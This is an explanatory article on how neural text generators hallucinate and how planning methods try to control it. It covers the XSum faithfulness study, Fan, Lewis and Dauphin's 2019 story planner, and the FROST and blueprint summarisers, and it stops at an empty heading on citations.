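# Controlling hallucination in neural text generation, from Fan, Lewis and Dauphin's 2019 story planner to current methods

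## What hallucination means in generated text

In text generation, a hallucination is content that a program presents as fact but that its source document, or the world, does not support. A summary of a patient's notes may add an allergy that the notes never mention, or a chatbot may cite a court case that never took place. Such errors are hard to spot because they read as fluently as correct answers. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word to computer vision, where it was first used favourably for adding plausible detail to sharpen a blurred image. Researchers on text generation later adopted it for output that strays from its input.

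Some methods for controlling hallucination fix the content of a text before a model words it, some supply documents to write from, some check a finished draft, and others change the training so that a model makes fewer false claims or declines to answer. *Strategies for Structuring Story Generation*, a 2019 paper by Angela Fan, Mike Lewis and Yann Dauphin, is also based on deciding content before wording, but its subject is coherent fiction and it does not measure hallucination.

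### How a generator picks its words

A neural text generator produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which usually runs to tens of thousands. A decoding procedure then picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

P(x₁ … xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

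Each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it. In a summariser, every factor also depends on the article.

The probabilities come from training by maximum likelihood. Developers collect example texts (for a summariser, articles paired with human-written reference summaries) and adjust the model's parameters to make those texts as probable as possible. They do this by minimising a loss, the sum over all reference tokens of −log P(token | earlier tokens, article). If the next reference token is "2019" and the model gives it a probability of 0.4, it adds 0.92 to the loss, using natural logarithms. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30. Training therefore shifts probability towards the tokens the reference writers used.

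Decoding rules differ in what they do with the result. Take a summariser at work on this short article, which adapts an example from Ji and colleagues:

> US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. Clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine have begun, but scientists doubt that one will be ready this year.

Suppose the model has produced "The first Ebola vaccine won approval in" and assigns 40% to "2019", 25% to "2014", 15% to "2021", 10% to "2020", 5% to "the" and the remaining 5% to all other tokens.

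| Rule | How it works | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Takes the most probable token every time | Always "2019" |
| Beam search | Keeps the b most probable partial texts at each step and extends them all | With b = 2, keeps "2019" and "2014". If the likeliest next token has 50% after "2019" and 90% after "2014", the "2014" text leads by 22.5% to 20% |
| Temperature | Divides the model's raw scores by t before turning them into probabilities, then draws at random | At t = 0.5, "2019" rises to 62% and "2021" falls to 9% |
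| Top-k | Draws at random from the k most probable tokens | k = 3 leaves "2019", "2014" and "2021", the last now at 19% |
| Nucleus (top-p) | Draws at random from the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities reach p | p = 0.9 leaves the four years, with "2021" at 17% |

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed why people draw tokens at random instead of always taking the likeliest one. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model, continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns. Beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, while sampling from the full distribution produced gibberish about "Bolivian Cavalleros". They blamed the gibberish on the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up often. Top-k sampling cuts off the tail at a fixed rank, which excludes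 suitable words where hundreds would fit and lets in unsuitable ones where only one or two would. They proposed nucleus sampling, which adjusts the cut-off to the shape of the distribution.

None of these steps checks a sentence against the article or the world. The loss depends only on how much probability the model gave to the reference writer's next token, whether that token states a truth, an error or a detail missing from the article. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) points out that this kind of training does not necessarily reward a model for keeping to its source. Decoding also uses only the model's probabilities. In the table, greedy decoding gets the year right because the model happened to give "2019" the highest probability. Beam search uses the same probabilities but produces the wrong year, because the sentence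 containing it is more likely as a whole. Once a wrong year is in the text, every later token depends on it, whereas in training the model continued only the reference writer's words. Ji and colleagues list this mismatch, called exposure bias, among the contributors to hallucination.

Even a mathematical guarantee about decoding covers only whether text is plausible, not whether it is accurate. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that rules which discard tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero true probability. "True" here refers to the distribution of human language, so the guarantee doesn't exclude a false sentence that somebody might well write. One of the whale stories that Holtzman and colleagues generated reads much like a news report, but it describes calves caught in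 the nets of working whaling stations in Western Australia, decades after the last one closed. Generators are right as often as they are because much of what people write is true, and training makes those true statements probable.

### Faithfulness, factuality and two kinds of hallucination

Whether a statement counts as a hallucination depends on what it ought to agree with. A text is faithful if it agrees with its source and factual if it agrees with the world. If an article contains a mistake, a summary that repeats it is faithful but not factual. Correcting the mistake would make the summary factual but not faithful. Some researchers treat the source as the "fact", which makes the two terms mean the same thing. Ji and colleagues follow Maynez and colleagues in distinguishing them.

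Three summaries of the vaccine article show the usual division:

- "US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019." This is faithful.
- "US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2014." This is an intrinsic hallucination, because it contradicts the source.
- "China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine." This is an extrinsic hallucination. The article does not mention China, so nobody can confirm or refute the sentence from it.

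The third sentence may still be true, and China did begin such trials in March 2020. Maynez and colleagues would accept additions that are factual and improve the summary, much as a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game. Ji and colleagues report that most researchers are warier, because the source cannot be used to verify such additions. Tolerance is low in summarisation and higher in open-ended conversation, where a reply should be engaging as well as faithful.

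The boundary between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination shifts slightly with the definition. Ji and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source. Maynez and colleagues call it intrinsic if it misuses the article's own terms, and extrinsic if it brings in terms from outside. "Approved in 2014" is intrinsic under both definitions. "Approved in 2021", which Ji and colleagues give as an example of an intrinsic error, looks extrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definition because 2021 appears nowhere in the article.

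The meaning has widened further with chatbots, which often answer without a source document. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, include logical contradictions as well as factual errors and fabrications. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to narrow the term by excluding answers in which a model expresses doubt, since the doubt warns the reader. Only 35% of the papers they audited define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

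Some researchers object to the word "hallucination". Psychiatrists use it for the perception of something that is not there, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that a language model perceives nothing. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for a false memory that a patient produces without intent to deceive, though they concede that fewer people understand it. NIST, the US standards agency, also chose "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). According to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*, Søren Østergaard and Kristoffer Nielbo find "hallucination" imprecise and potentially stigmatising, and would rather name the particular error, for instance a "hasty generalization". Hicks, Humphries and Slater, in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), prefer "bullshit",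 which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech indifferent to truth. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, reject even the phrase "make up facts" as too human. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions of "AI hallucination" and found no consistent use. "Confabulation", the leading alternative, is also used inconsistently. Farquhar and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, reserve it for wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, whereas Kim and colleagues, who keep "hallucination" as the cover term, use "confabulation" for wrong answers that no rephrasing of the question corrects.

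### The XSum study

An early count by Maynez and colleagues made the problem prominent. They used XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles. Each reference summary is the one-sentence introduction written by the article's journalist, which a model has to produce from the rest of the article. They drew 500 test articles at random and took five summaries of each, four from neural systems and one from the journalist. Three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs, marked every span of the summary that the article did not support, and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked at least one word in common.

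One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. One system's output reported the election of "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", and another's called Goldsmith's Labour rival, Sadiq Khan, a "former London mayor". "Nigel" is an extrinsic hallucination because the name is not in the article. "Former London mayor" is an intrinsic hallucination because the article mentions both Khan and the office but does not say he had held it.

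| Summaries by | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either | Faithful or factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen (recurrent network that can copy words from the article) | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| TConvS2S (convolutional network) | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S (Transformer, from random starting values) | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S (Transformer, from the pretrained model BERT) | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
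| Journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | – |

For the last column, annotators searched Wikipedia and Google for evidence on the 1,869 system summaries with marked spans. Among summaries with an extrinsic hallucination, all three annotators confirmed only between 3% (PtGen) and 10% (BertS2S) as factual. This count is strict, because a sentence with one false detail counts as non-factual even if its other additions are correct. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) later labelled each entity (such as a named person, place or organisation) in XSum summaries separately.

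TranS2S and BertS2S have nearly the same design and differ mainly in their starting values, so the gap between their results is fair evidence that pretraining on large amounts of text helps. Even with pretraining, almost three of every four BertS2S summaries contained a hallucination.

That rate applies to XSum, not to summarisation in general. Maynez and colleagues expected longer summaries to be harder still, but human ratings in *FEQA* (2020) suggest otherwise for summaries that stay close to the article's wording. Systems were far more faithful after training on CNN and Daily Mail articles, where such summaries are the norm, than after training on XSum. On XSum, two of the systems made faithfulness errors in more than half their sentences. The systems are old, but the annotations are still in use. The model report *Thomson* (2026) includes a test of 1,250 items from them.

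### Reference texts with unsupported details

Much of the explanation is in the bottom row of the table, which shows that the journalists' own sentences went beyond the article in 76.9% of cases. This happens because an introduction often includes facts that the rest of the piece does not repeat, such as a first name or the year of an election. The journalist knew these facts, but the model has only the article and whatever its training left in its parameters.

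Suppose an article refers throughout to "Mr Smith" and the reference summary begins "Labour MP John Smith". Nothing in the article shows that his first name is John, but the loss is high unless the model gives "John" a high probability. Over thousands of such pairs, training lowers the loss by making the model more likely to generate a first name at that point, especially one that often goes with the surname. When the model later summarises an article about a different Mr Smith, it will probably generate a first name again, and that name may well be wrong.

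The XSum figures fit this account. The systems added outside material in 63% to 72% of their summaries, close to the journalists' 73%, but most of the systems' additions failed the fact check. Maynez and colleagues presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them. In training, the systems had learned to add material about as often as the journalists did, without gaining the knowledge that made the journalists' additions correct.

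Other datasets have the same flaw. WIKIBIO pairs the fact box of a Wikipedia biography with the article's first sentence, treating the sentence as a description of the box. Ji and colleagues cite a finding that 62% of those sentences contain information missing from the box. One remedy is to score each pair for unsupported content and discard the worst pairs, but this also discards the supported parts of sentences that have only a few unsupported words. For tables, some researchers instead correct the input to match the reference.

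Clean data would not eliminate hallucination. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which models hallucinated even though sources and references hardly diverged. On XSum, the systems made intrinsic errors in 17% to 20% of summaries and the journalists in 7%, so the references cannot account for all of the systems' errors. Some errors come from faulty processing of the input, as when a model mixes up two similar entities. Others come from pretraining, which gave BertS2S the best scores on XSum but can also lead a model to rely on associations already in its parameters over the source document.

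## How Fan, Lewis and Dauphin planned stories before writing them

Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2019), in *Strategies for Structuring Story Generation*, wanted computer-written fiction to be more coherent and more varied. Their system takes a short prompt and writes a story of a few hundred words. Faithfulness and factuality do not apply, because the story has no source document to agree with and its events need not have happened. Fan, Lewis and Dauphin count a made-up name for a character or town as a success if it suits the story. In a news summary, a made-up name would be an extrinsic hallucination. Coherence is still the usual goal in story generation. Ma, Susilo and colleagues (2026), in *Text-to-Text Automatic Story Generation*, give the field's aim as "coherent, engaging, and contextually consistent narratives".

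Story generators of the time produced neighbouring sentences that fitted together well enough, but the plots were incoherent and the characters inconsistent. Fan and colleagues thought that a model working word by word has trouble capturing how plot points hundreds of words apart are related. They therefore had the system generate the events first, in a condensed form that brings distant events closer together, and add the wording and names later.

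### The WritingPrompts stories

The training data came from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas and other users write the stories. For *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018), Fan, Lewis and Dauphin had downloaded three years of posts and removed bot posts, moderators' comments and anything under 30 words. That left 303,358 pairs of prompts and stories, with prompts averaging 28 words and stories 734. Researchers still use the collection. *STORYTELLER* (2025), which describes a system that plans a story's plot points before writing, includes a test on 200 of the prompts.

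A prompt constrains a story far less than an article constrains its summary. One prompt is "The Mage, the Warrior, and the Priest", and the story written for it opens with a breeze carrying the scent of dust and old stone. The forum users who write the stories need not meet every requirement of a prompt. In 2018 Fan and colleagues found that ordinary networks made little use of the prompt, because the next word was much easier to predict from the preceding words of the story.

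For the Fusion model, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin trained one network to write stories from prompts, froze it, and trained a second network that also received the first one's internal states. The frozen network already supplied common words and punctuation, so the second learned what the first had missed. For the prompt "Gates of Hell", the second network contributed mainly rarer words such as "horned" and "robe". Human judges matched stories to their prompts 7% more accurately with the Fusion model. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (2019) still calls it state of the art, so it was a fair baseline for the 2019 story planner. The Fusion model writes the whole story in one stage, directly from the prompt.

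The 2018 work took a small step towards planning by using one network to generate a prompt and the Fusion model to write a story from it. Judges preferred these stories to those of a plain language model 67% of the time, but the two systems also differed in architecture, so the figure does not isolate the benefit of the prompt.

### From verbs to names in three stages

The 2019 system first turns the prompt into an action plan, a sequence of verbs with their arguments (the people and things that take part in each action). Fan and colleagues obtained plans for training through semantic role labelling, which automatically identifies who does what to whom. "John ate the cake" and "the cake that John ate" receive the same analysis, so the plan records the event without fixing its wording. Each entry lists the verb, then its core arguments in a fixed order, and omits details such as time and place.

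One plan that the system generated reads as follows, with ent0 standing for a character who has no name yet:

| Verb | Doer | Other arguments |
|---|---|---|
| dressed | by my boxers | ent0; as ent0 walked to the kitchen |
| walked | ent0 | – |
| turned on | ent0 | the water |
| poured | ent0 | a cup of coffee; in |
| sat down | – | ent0 |

The sequence describes a plausible morning, although the first entry lists the boxers as doing the dressing. A second network expands the plan into a story that still contains placeholders such as ent0. Another network replaces each placeholder with a name, a pronoun or a description such as "the captain".

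### Training the stages separately

Nobody had written plans for the Reddit stories, so Fan and colleagues extracted them by running existing language-analysis tools on the finished texts. Call a story x and a possible plan z. Many different plans might lead to the same story, and the probability of the story is the sum over all of them. The loss is the negative logarithm of that sum:

L = −log Σ_z p(x|z) p(z)

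Here p(z) is the probability of the plan and p(x|z) the probability of the story given the plan. Both also depend on the prompt. There are far too many possible plans to add up, so the method keeps a single term, the one for the plan z* that the tools extract from x. No term is negative, which means that one term cannot exceed the whole sum, and its negative logarithm cannot be lower than the true loss:

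L ≤ −log p(x|z*) − log p(z*)

Suppose the model gives the extracted plan a probability of 0.2 and the story, given that plan, a probability of 0.1, for a product of 0.02. If all other plans together add 0.005, the true loss is −log 0.025, or 3.69, and the bound is −log 0.02, or 3.91. Training lowers the bound, and the true loss is never higher than the bound.

The two terms on the right share only z*, which the tools have fixed before training begins. One network can therefore learn to produce z* from the prompt while another learns to produce x from z*, each by ordinary maximum likelihood and without the other's output. The step from placeholders to names can be trained separately for the same reason. Separate training also lets developers design each network for its own task.

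Training the networks separately creates exposure bias between stages. The second network learns from plans extracted from human stories, but in use it receives another network's plans, including their mistakes. Fan and colleagues report that many of their poor stories went wrong in an early stage and that the later networks could not recover.

Action plans were the easiest of the four kinds of plan to generate, with a loss of 2.72, compared with 4.20 for a summary of the story, 5.05 for a version made of shortened sentences and 6.92 for a list of keywords. Keywords tend to be the rare, striking words of a story, and Fan and colleagues concluded that rare words should mostly appear in the last stage. Action plans also contain labels and separators that are easy to predict, so their low loss does not by itself show that they are good plans.

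### Keeping verbs varied

Computer-written stories tend to repeat a few common verbs. The 2019 system counters this through attention, the mechanism a network uses to weigh earlier tokens when it computes the next one. Several attention "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own weights. Fan and colleagues reserved one head for verbs by masking out everything else, so it can draw only on the verbs already in the plan. If the plan has no verbs yet, the head uses an empty padding token.

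Planning actions without this head produced an average of 14.4 different verbs per story, and adding it raised the average to 15.9. The share of verbs outside the five most common rose from 62.5% to 64.9%.

### Keeping track of characters

A story may refer to one character as "Bilbo Baggins", "he" and "the hobbit". Before a network can learn to handle such references, something has to decide which of them belong together. Fan and colleagues tried two ways of doing this:

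- Named-entity recognition finds the names of people, organisations and places and gives identical strings the same placeholder. "Bilbo Baggins" always becomes one placeholder, but "Bilbo" becomes another, and "he" stays as it is. The naming network makes one choice per placeholder and uses it throughout.
- Coreference resolution groups all expressions that refer to the same thing, pronouns and descriptions included. The naming network then chooses a wording for every mention separately. Its input consists of the story with placeholders, the words around the mention and the wordings it has already produced for the same placeholder.

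To encourage consistent names, the naming network can copy. At each step it computes

p_copy(h) = σ(w_copy · h)

where h is the network's current internal state, w_copy is a list of learned weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If this classifier favours copying, the network repeats the earlier name token that has the highest attention value. Otherwise it generates a new one. Unlike PtGen in the XSum study, it copies from names that the system itself has generated, not from a source article.

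New names are also difficult because a network that generates words from a fixed list cannot produce a name missing from the list and rarely produces the rare ones on it. Fan and colleagues compared networks that generate whole words, word fragments or single characters. They tested how often each network gave the human author's wording a higher probability than nine random alternatives. For the first mention of an entity, the character-level network did so 64% of the time, the word-fragment network 48% and the whole-word network 42%. Against 99 alternatives, the character-level network did so 36% of the time.

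More context also helped. The character-level network's score fell from 64% to 59% when it received only the part of the story before the mention, and to 50% when it received just the nearby words. A left-to-right generator cannot use the later part of a story to choose a name, because it has not been written yet. Given a passage about an obsolete monarchy, the naming network filled the gaps with "The princess" and "The Queen".

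Fan and colleagues constructed a sentence to show what the tracking achieves. In it, John takes his dog to a woman's house. She strokes it and sneezes, and he realises he had forgotten that she is allergic to something, which the model has to name. The Fusion model fills the gap with "tuna". This fits the words just before it, since people can be allergic to fish, but it doesn't explain the sneeze. The coreference version fills the gap with "the dog". Its naming network uses the whole sentence and, when a placeholder stands for something already mentioned, the earlier wordings too, here "his dog" and "him". This is a single constructed example, and filling a marked gap is easier than continuing a text freely.

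### Judges, rival planners and human stories

Other researchers had also split story writing into planning and wording. In *Plan-And-Write*, Yao, Peng and colleagues (2018) planned five-sentence stories by choosing one keyword for each sentence. For the title "The Virus", their system planned "work, fix, called, found, day" and wrote about a repair company that removes a computer virus. They compared fixing the whole plan in advance with choosing each keyword just before writing its sentence. Given the same title, the second method produced a story whose narrator works on a computer and then searches the house for it. Judges preferred the fixed-plan stories by 50% to 30%, and preferred them to stories from a similar system without a plan by 41% to 34%.

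*A Skeleton-Based Model for Promoting Coherence Among Sentences in Narrative Story Generation* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) describes a model that writes the key phrases of each sentence, called its skeleton, and then expands them into the full sentence. To reduce sentences to skeletons, the researchers trained an extractor, first on a collection of shortened sentences. Because the style of these sentences differed greatly from that of stories, they then refined the extractor by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards outputs that score higher. A skeleton scored well if it was easy to predict from the preceding text and sufficient to rebuild the sentence. Judges rated the coherence of the resulting stories at 5.6 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.1 for the best rival model.

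Fan and colleagues built their own versions of the keyword and skeleton approaches for stories of WritingPrompts length. Their keyword planner used ten key phrases per story instead of one keyword per sentence. Their compression planner used the same shortened sentences as Xu and colleagues, but they do not mention reinforcement learning in describing it. They also tested a planner that used summaries from a network trained to summarise CNN and Daily Mail articles. The action plan outperformed these versions, but that does not rule out other ways of planning fiction with keywords, skeletons or summaries.

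Every system wrote at least 150 words, and Fan and colleagues cut longer stories at the sentence end nearest to 250 words. They sampled each token from the ten most likely. For each model, three judges compared each of 100 stories with a competitor's story and marked the one they preferred, without being told which system wrote which. The judges preferred the planned stories to the Fusion model's in about 60% of comparisons, and action plans and entity tracking each contributed to the gain. They also preferred the full system's stories to those of all three rival planners.

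A 60% share of 300 judgments has a margin of error of about six percentage points. The margin is wider if the three judges of a story tended to agree, up to about ten points if they always did. Crowd ratings of stories can also be unreliable. In *STORIUM*, Akoury, Wang and colleagues (2020) asked three crowd workers to rate each of 100 generated passages per model and found agreement barely above chance, with κ between 0.07 and 0.20 (0 means chance and 1 full agreement). Most workers had not read the long story context. When they were shown the passages alone, agreement on fluency and coherence improved, but agreement on how likeable a passage was stayed below 0.2. Choosing between two short stories is easier, and on that task Yao and colleagues' judges reached agreement of 0.34 to 0.38 on overall preference.

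Automatic counts avoid the problem of taste and show where the planned stories differ:

| Average per story | Fusion, one stage | Planned | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different verbs | 10.3 | 15.9 | 34.0 |
| Different entity names | 0.47 | 2.16 (named entities) or 1.59 (coreference) | 2.99 |
| Coreference chains | 2.89 | 4.09 (named entities) or 4.27 (coreference) | 4.77 |
| Different wordings per chain | 2.42 | 2.49 (named entities) or 3.15 (coreference) | 3.41 |

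A coreference chain is a set of at least two expressions for the same thing. The coreference version uses fewer different names than the named-entity version because it repeats earlier names and uses more pronouns, as human authors do. Its number of chains is close to that of human stories, but it uses fewer than half as many different verbs. Counting chains measures how often a story refers back to something, but not whether it does so in the right place.

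### What carries over to factual writing

A plan is short and readable, so a person or a program can check it before a model turns it into prose. If the XSum system that produced the name "Nigel Goldsmith" had first listed it in a plan, a simple comparison with the article would have shown that the name did not appear there.

The story planner would not have helped at that point, because its plans contain placeholders such as ent0 where a checker needs names. Leaving rare words until later makes generation easier, but in a news summary the rare words are often the names and numbers that most need checking. In *Planning with Learned Entity Prompts for Abstractive Summarization*, Narayan, Zhao and colleagues (2021) instead have the model list a summary's entities before writing it. They cite Yao and colleagues among earlier work on story planning, but not the 2019 paper by Fan, Lewis and Dauphin.

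Consistent reference is also useful in factual text, where writing "tuna" for "the dog" would be an error, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the naming network gave a politician the wrong first name, the copy mechanism would make it easier to repeat that name throughout the rest of the text. In the article about the Ebola vaccine, a system could keep track of the vaccine, the regulators and both years and still wrongly date the approval to 2014.

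A story also does not always follow its plan. In Yao and colleagues' system, only 78% of the keywords in fixed plans appeared in the stories, so the finished text can still contain errors even when the plan has been checked.

The method's largest gap is that no stage checks its output against evidence. The first network generates a probable plan, and the later stages add probable wording and names. This is what a user wants for a novel, but in a news summary it can give a Mr Smith the wrong first name.

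The preferences of fiction readers are a poor guide here as well. In Yao and colleagues' analysis of their judges' choices, coherence had a weight of 41%, interest 39% and keeping to the title only 20%. Akoury and colleagues interviewed ten writers who had used their story generator. Three found it inspiring or useful, mostly as a source of names for characters and places, while four complained that it made up facts and introduced new characters. The writers could recognize these inventions because they knew their own stories, but a program checking a summary for inventions needs the original article to compare it with.

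## Plans that keep summaries to their sources

Narayan and colleagues built a system called FROST that compares the summary's plan with the article. The plan is an entity chain, a list of the names, dates and numbers that the summary will mention, in order. If the chain contains an entity that the article lacks, a program deletes it, and the model rewrites the summary from the shortened chain.

### Planning with a chain of entities

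Nobody has to write plans for the training data. A tagger finds the names in each reference summary, text patterns pick out the dates and numbers, and the resulting chain goes in front of the summary. The model learns to generate the chain and the summary as one continuous text. With d for the article, c for the chain and s for the summary, the probability is

P(c, s | d) = P(c | d) × P(s | c, d)

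The 2019 story planner splits the probability in the same way but trains a separate network for each part. In FROST, a single network produces both the entity chain and the summary, so a program can easily stop the model after the chain, edit the chain and let the model continue from the edited version. Narayan and colleagues also expected the model to choose entities better, because listing them in advance makes it depend less on the words it has just written.

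They started from PEGASUS, a Google summariser, and trained it further to plan. On XSum, the BBC dataset, the entities in the summaries then matched those in the references slightly better, scoring 55.5 out of 100 instead of 53.5. However, the training chains come from the journalists' sentences, so the model also learns to plan names that the article lacks.

### What happens when an entity is deleted

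According to the reference summary of one test article, the football club Walsall signed the defender Luke Leahy from Falkirk on a two-year contract. FROST produced the chain "Walsall | Falkirk | Liam Leahy | two" and the sentence "Walsall have signed Falkirk defender Liam Leahy on a two-year deal." The program found neither "Liam" nor "two" in the article and deleted both from the chain. Given the remaining chain, "Walsall | Falkirk | Leahy", the model generated "Walsall have signed Falkirk defender Leahy on a free transfer."

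The new summary drops the wrong first name. It also drops the length of the contract, which was probably correct because the reference gives the same figure, and adds the claim that the move was a "free transfer". Narayan and colleagues mark unsupported entities in colour in this example, but "free transfer" is not an entity, so it is unmarked. A second version of FROST, given the same three entities, wrote that Leahy had moved "for an undisclosed fee", which is some evidence against the phrase. A free transfer involves no fee, so the article cannot support both phrases and may support neither. Sentences about signings often end with the terms of the deal, and the model probably added a common one.

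The check also misses errors in which the summary attaches an entity to the wrong fact, because an entity passes if it occurs anywhere in the article. In a published FROST example, the article reports a warning from Lord Browne, a former head of BP. When the researchers replaced the chain with "Brent Crude | Unions", the model attributed the warning to "the former chief executive of the Unions".

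### FROST's results on easy and hard articles

Narayan and colleagues split the XSum test set by whether every entity in the reference summary also occurs in the article. About 3,500 examples met this condition, and about 7,800 had at least one entity that was not in the article. They also built a second training set from only the training examples that met the condition. This left 62,700 of the 204,000 examples, since more than two thirds of the journalists' summaries contained an entity missing from the article.

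Entity precision is the share of a summary's entities that occur in the article. Three people rated each summary's faithfulness from 1 (fully unfaithful) to 5 (fully faithful).

| Training data and system | Precision, no outside entities in reference | Precision, outside entities in reference | Rating, no outside entities | Rating, outside entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All: PEGASUS, no plan | 0.800 | 0.361 | 4.20 | 3.15 |
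| All: FROST | 0.751 | 0.357 | 4.13 | 3.31 |
| All: FROST with deletion | 0.943 | 0.746 | 4.09 | 3.53 |
| Filtered: PEGASUS, no plan | 0.887 | 0.501 | 4.39 | 3.37 |
| Filtered: FROST | 0.806 | 0.491 | 4.19 | 3.55 |
| Filtered: FROST with deletion | 0.943 | 0.826 | 4.41 | 3.85 |

Without deletion, FROST had lower entity precision than PEGASUS on both groups of articles. Deletion raised precision sharply, which was almost inevitable because the program removes exactly the entities that the measure counts as errors. Precision stays below 1 because the model is not forced to follow the chain. On the harder articles, about a quarter of the entities in the rewritten summaries still did not appear in the source.

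The human ratings are a better test, and they changed much less. With the full training data, deletion raised the rating from 3.31 to 3.53 on the harder articles and lowered it from 4.13 to 4.09 on the easier ones. Neither change was statistically significant. Narayan and colleagues describe the human ratings as improving across the board, but the rating on the easier articles fell. The raters saw summaries of only 50 articles from each group, and on the easier articles no two systems differed significantly.

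On the harder articles, FROST with both filtering and deletion scored significantly higher than plain PEGASUS and the original FROST, but not significantly higher than FROST with only one of the two. Filtering also helped PEGASUS, which has no plan, so part of the improvement comes from cleaner training data.

ROUGE, a common automatic score that measures how many words a summary shares with the reference, would have hidden the benefit. On the harder articles, deletion with the full training data lowered one version of ROUGE from 49.0 to 44.9, as expected when the references themselves contain names that are not in the articles. But people rated the overall quality of summaries from the shortened plans higher, at 3.13 compared with 2.81 without deletion.

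### Questions and answers instead of names

An entity chain does not specify what the summary will say about each entity. *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint* (Narayan, Maynez and colleagues, 2022) replaced the chain with a list of questions and answers, called a blueprint. One blueprint, for a text about a sports car, includes the question "Who built the Shelby Mustang from 1969 to 1970?" and the answer "Ford". The text also mentions Shelby American, which built the car in earlier years. If a plan confused the two companies, an entity check would find both names in the source and accept them, but a program that answered the question from the source could detect the mistake.

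The training blueprints again come from the reference summaries. For the text about the car, a question-writing model produced 18 candidate pairs, and three filters cut them to four:

- The first discards a pair if answering the question from the text gives a different answer. One pair gave 1970 as the last year in which Shelby American built the car, but the text says 1968.
- The second splits the text into short statements and prefers the question whose answer comes last in each, because sentences usually end with their new information.
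- The third keeps the pairs that cover most of the text with the least overlap.

Narayan and colleagues then trained several versions of LongT5, a three-billion-parameter model for long inputs. The end-to-end version generates the whole blueprint and then the summary. Another plans with the answers alone, so its plan resembles an entity chain. The iterative version plans one sentence, writes it and then plans the next. For comparison, they trained two separate networks, one to plan and one to write, as in the story planner.

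They used three datasets. The task is to write long answers to search queries in AQuaMuSe, openings for Wikipedia articles in WikiCatSum, and recaps of television episodes in SummScreen. The table gives the percentage of summary sentences that, according to a classifier, follow from the source.

| System | AQuaMuSe | WikiCatSum | SummScreen |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 82.5 | 56.1 | 8.4 |
| Two separate networks | 61.4 | 49.7 | 1.2 |
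| End-to-end blueprint | 83.6 | 60.6 | 8.5 |
| Answers only | 83.4 | 52.1 | 9.6 |
| Iterative blueprint | 84.8 | 64.4 | 20.8 |
| Iterative, after deletion | 85.5 | 66.6 | 24.1 |

The iterative version was significantly more faithful than the system without a plan on all three datasets. The separate networks did worst because the second had to work from poor blueprints produced by the first. The classifier reads a long transcript in pieces and takes the best score from any one piece, so it can miss support for a plot point that is spread over several scenes. The very low scores for television recaps therefore do not mean that most of the sentences were invented, and the differences between systems are more informative than the scores themselves.

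A recap of an episode of the crime series *CSI* shows what the questions add. In the episode, a man eats himself to death after a meal at a restaurant called Aunt Jackpot's Pretzels. The version that planned only answers used the right name in the wrong role when it generated the claim that the investigation "leads to Jackpot's pretzels as the killer". The iterative version correctly described the place as a restaurant where the man had been eating.

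It also followed its plans more closely. Human judges found that its television recaps left out 12% of the planned pairs, compared with 27% for the end-to-end version and 63% for the answers-only version. The end-to-end version left out pairs partly because it ran out of room. The model can generate only 512 tokens, and for these recaps a reference summary and its blueprint together average 598 words, compared with 127 for the summary alone.

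A sentence that follows its plan can still be false, because it repeats any mistake in the plan. For a text about the novelist Abraham Verghese, the iterative version generated a question about the year his novel *Cutting for Stone* won the Man Booker Prize, gave the answer "2007" and repeated the claim in its summary. The novel appeared in 2009 and never won the prize. Narayan and colleagues therefore deleted the question-answer pairs whose questions could not be answered from the source, and had the model write from the rest. This raised the faithfulness score of every blueprint version on every dataset, by between 0.3 and 4.6 points. It usually lowered ROUGE slightly, along with the number of the reference's questions that could be answered from the summary. Allowing only one pair per sentence worked about as well as deletion, with no check against the source, apparently because simpler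 sentences leave less room for error.

Judges did not always prefer the more faithful summaries. When they chose the best summary for content and fluency, they picked the system without a plan in 49% of AQuaMuSe comparisons and the iterative system in 30%. On television recaps, the shares were nearly equal, at 42% and 44%.

### Plans that lead to citations

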